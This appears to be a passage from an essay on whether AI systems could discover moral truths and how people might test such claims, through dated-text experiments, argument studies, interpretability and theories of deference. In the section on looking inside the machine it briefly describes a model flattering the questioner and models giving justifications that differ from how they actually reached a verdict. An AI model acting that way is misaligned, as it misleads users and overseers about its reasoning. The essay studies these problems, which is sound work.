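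A positive result could still mislead, because a machine that is better at remembering its training texts is also better at remembering any modern texts that leaked into them. Luo and colleagues found leaks mainly in the more capable historical models, which were the only ones that could recall much. Leaked texts could raise both the science and ethics scores, making it look as though success in science had transferred to ethics.

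The plan would be most reliable for moral questions that depend on disputed facts, because a machine's record of finding facts is directly relevant to them. It offers weaker evidence on questions about basic principles, but still some, because a machine that reasons badly about everything people can check is unlikely to be exceptionally good at moral reasoning.

### An argument people can follow

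People could also examine the machine's argument for themselves. In that case they wouldn't need to know how reliable the machine is.

In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish two ways of learning from someone, deference and inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she defers to him, and her knowledge depends on his reliability. If he points at the window and she looks, he has inspired her to find out for herself, and her knowledge depends on her own eyes.

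People can even learn by inspiration from someone who doesn't know what they are talking about. In another example from Landes and colleagues, two coworkers, Sonja and Rahij, have a running joke in which each accuses the other of getting the statistics wrong. One day Sonja hears the joke, thinks back over her draft and realizes that she has made a mistake, which Rahij knew nothing about. Landes and colleagues conclude that people could likewise learn moral truths from an AI system without worrying about whether it believes or understands what it produces. They mention a study in which professional Go players improved after seeing how AI systems played, and they think machines might offer new ways of thinking about ethics too.

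This route requires evidence that people have understood the argument, because someone who agrees with a long explanation may just have been impressed by its length and taken the machine's word for it.

An experiment could test whether people who accept a machine's moral conclusion are responding to its reasons or deferring to the machine. Researchers would give several groups the same conclusion from the same machine. One group would see only the conclusion, another would also see the machine's argument, and a third would see the conclusion with a similar-sounding argument that has a serious gap in it. People were responding to reasons if the good argument changed far more minds than the faulty one, and deferring if the faulty argument changed just as many. Researchers could then check whether those who changed their minds could defend the conclusion against objections and apply it to a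 case the machine hadn't mentioned. They could also tell another group that the argument came from a person, to see whether the machine's reputation had influenced the results.

People don't automatically adopt a machine's moral views. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and measured their opinions before and after. On a seven-point scale, those who used talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66. But they were hardly more likely than those who used GPT-5.5 to report that they had reconsidered their own values. This is only mildly reassuring, because they knew that talkie's views were a hundred years old, and they might be less guarded with a machine that seemed wiser than they were.

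People may accept a machine's moral argument for good reasons and still be wrong, because even careful readers can miss the flaw in a clever argument. Researchers could test for this by asking the machine to argue as well as it can for the opposite conclusion. If that argument persuades just as many careful readers, their agreement is not evidence for either side. The best evidence would be an argument that survived years of attempts to refute it, especially by people who had something to lose if it was correct.

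Rejection of a moral argument is weaker evidence against it than acceptance is for it. The Quaker meetings of 1688 could follow the Germantown petition but declined to act on it. A correct moral argument may fail at first because it is inconvenient, so one unsuccessful experiment is not enough reason to give up on it.

Anthropic also favours argument. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, the company hopes that if Claude comes to see further than humans on ethics, it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too. For now, Claude is meant to behave conventionally by default, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This is sensible while nobody can tell a moral discovery from a malfunction, but a machine with the same instructions in 1700 might have rejected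 its own conclusion that slavery was wrong.

### Looking inside the machine

Researchers who can study how a machine produced its answer may be able to tell whether it repeated a judgement, applied a principle or did something more. The machine's own explanation isn't enough, because models often use one type of argument to reach a verdict and give another to justify it.

Researchers could trace an answer to its sources, as Luo and colleagues did with the Civil Rights Act. If the 1700 machine's verdict on slavery depended mainly on three sermons by one abolitionist, it would not be a discovery. If no small set of texts made much difference, the machine might have combined many of them, or it might have read the same idea in hundreds of places. Researchers would have to look at what the texts say to tell which.

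Another approach is to interfere with the machine's internal signals. Suppose researchers switch off signals that respond to reports of whippings and of families sold apart, and the machine stops condemning slavery but answers questions about geography as well as before. That would suggest that it had condemned slavery partly because of what happened to the captives. If it stopped condemning slavery only when they switched off signals that respond to what the questioner seems to want, it had been flattering the questioner.

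Such experiments can also mislead. Researchers have to decide what a signal represents, and they may call it "injustice" because it responds to cases they consider unjust. In the 1700 machine, the same signal might represent only what its authors condemned, and cases such as theft and murder would not reveal the difference. A machine may also have several routes to the same answer, and then switching off the one it used would not change the answer.

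Evidence about a machine's internal processing can rule out a moral discovery more easily than it can confirm one. We could reject the claim of discovery if this evidence showed that the machine had copied its verdict from a sermon or was trying to please the user. But a record of how the machine reached its verdict is not an account in Floridi's sense, so someone would still have to assess the reasons for the verdict.

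### Taking a machine's word for it

All this evidence might support a machine's moral claim even when nobody can follow the argument for it. Suppose a machine has done well on dated texts, its conclusions match those of machines built separately, and it has an excellent record in science. It then concludes that erasing one's memories of the dead is always wrong, and produces a proof that would take a lifetime to read. Could people know this by relying on the machine, without following the proof themselves?

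Landes and colleagues point out that we can know many things on other people's word, such as who the last Byzantine emperor was or why the sky is blue. But they object to deferring to others about morality, partly because it doesn't spread understanding. They also worry that people who follow a machine's moral advice will lose the ability to judge for themselves, much as drivers who rely on satellite navigation get worse at finding their way. If the machine broke down, its users would be no better at ethics than before they had it.

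These concerns about whether users become better people are good reasons not to rely on a moral machine for everything, but they don't show that users can't know its answers are true. Someone might defer to the machine on one question and keep thinking about the rest.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) considers when people should defer to AI systems in general. It favours a "total evidence" view, under which users should add a system's judgement to their own reasons. It contrasts this with what it calls AI preemptionism, under which users should replace their own reasons with the judgement of a system that is a better authority. On the total evidence view, users should defer strongly by default where a system has a well-established advantage, but stop if they find signs of systematic bias, if the question lies outside the system's area, or if other authorities contradict it.

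Suppose a machine correctly labels 90 per cent of true moral claims and 90 per cent of false ones, and it labels as true the claim that erasing memories is always wrong. Someone who replaces her own opinion with the machine's will be 90 per cent confident in the claim. Someone who combines the two should become about 79 per cent confident if she began at 30 per cent, and about 8 per cent confident if she began at 1 per cent.

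Keeping one's own reasons protects against bad machines, but it also protects prejudices. A planter who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that slavery was always wrong could listen to this very reliable machine, combine the evidence correctly and still think slavery was almost certainly permissible. He would do better to replace his opinion with the machine's if the machine was that reliable, but much worse if it had learned its ethics from other planters.

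The total evidence view also relies on the machine having a well-established advantage, which is hardest to establish for new moral questions. A good track record in physics, or even on moral questions that people have already settled, may not show that a machine is reliable about new ones. It seems possible to know a moral truth on a machine's word if the machine is reliable about questions of that kind. But people would struggle to find good grounds for thinking that it is, and many philosophers would say that without such grounds they don't know.

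People who can't follow a machine's proof of a moral claim might still have good reason to act on it. A slaveholder given a proof by a well-tested machine that slavery was wrong would not need to be certain of it before freeing the people he held, because he would lose money if the proof was mistaken, but they would remain enslaved if it was right and he ignored it. The same reasoning calls for much more caution when the new claim would permit people to do something to others that they had thought forbidden.
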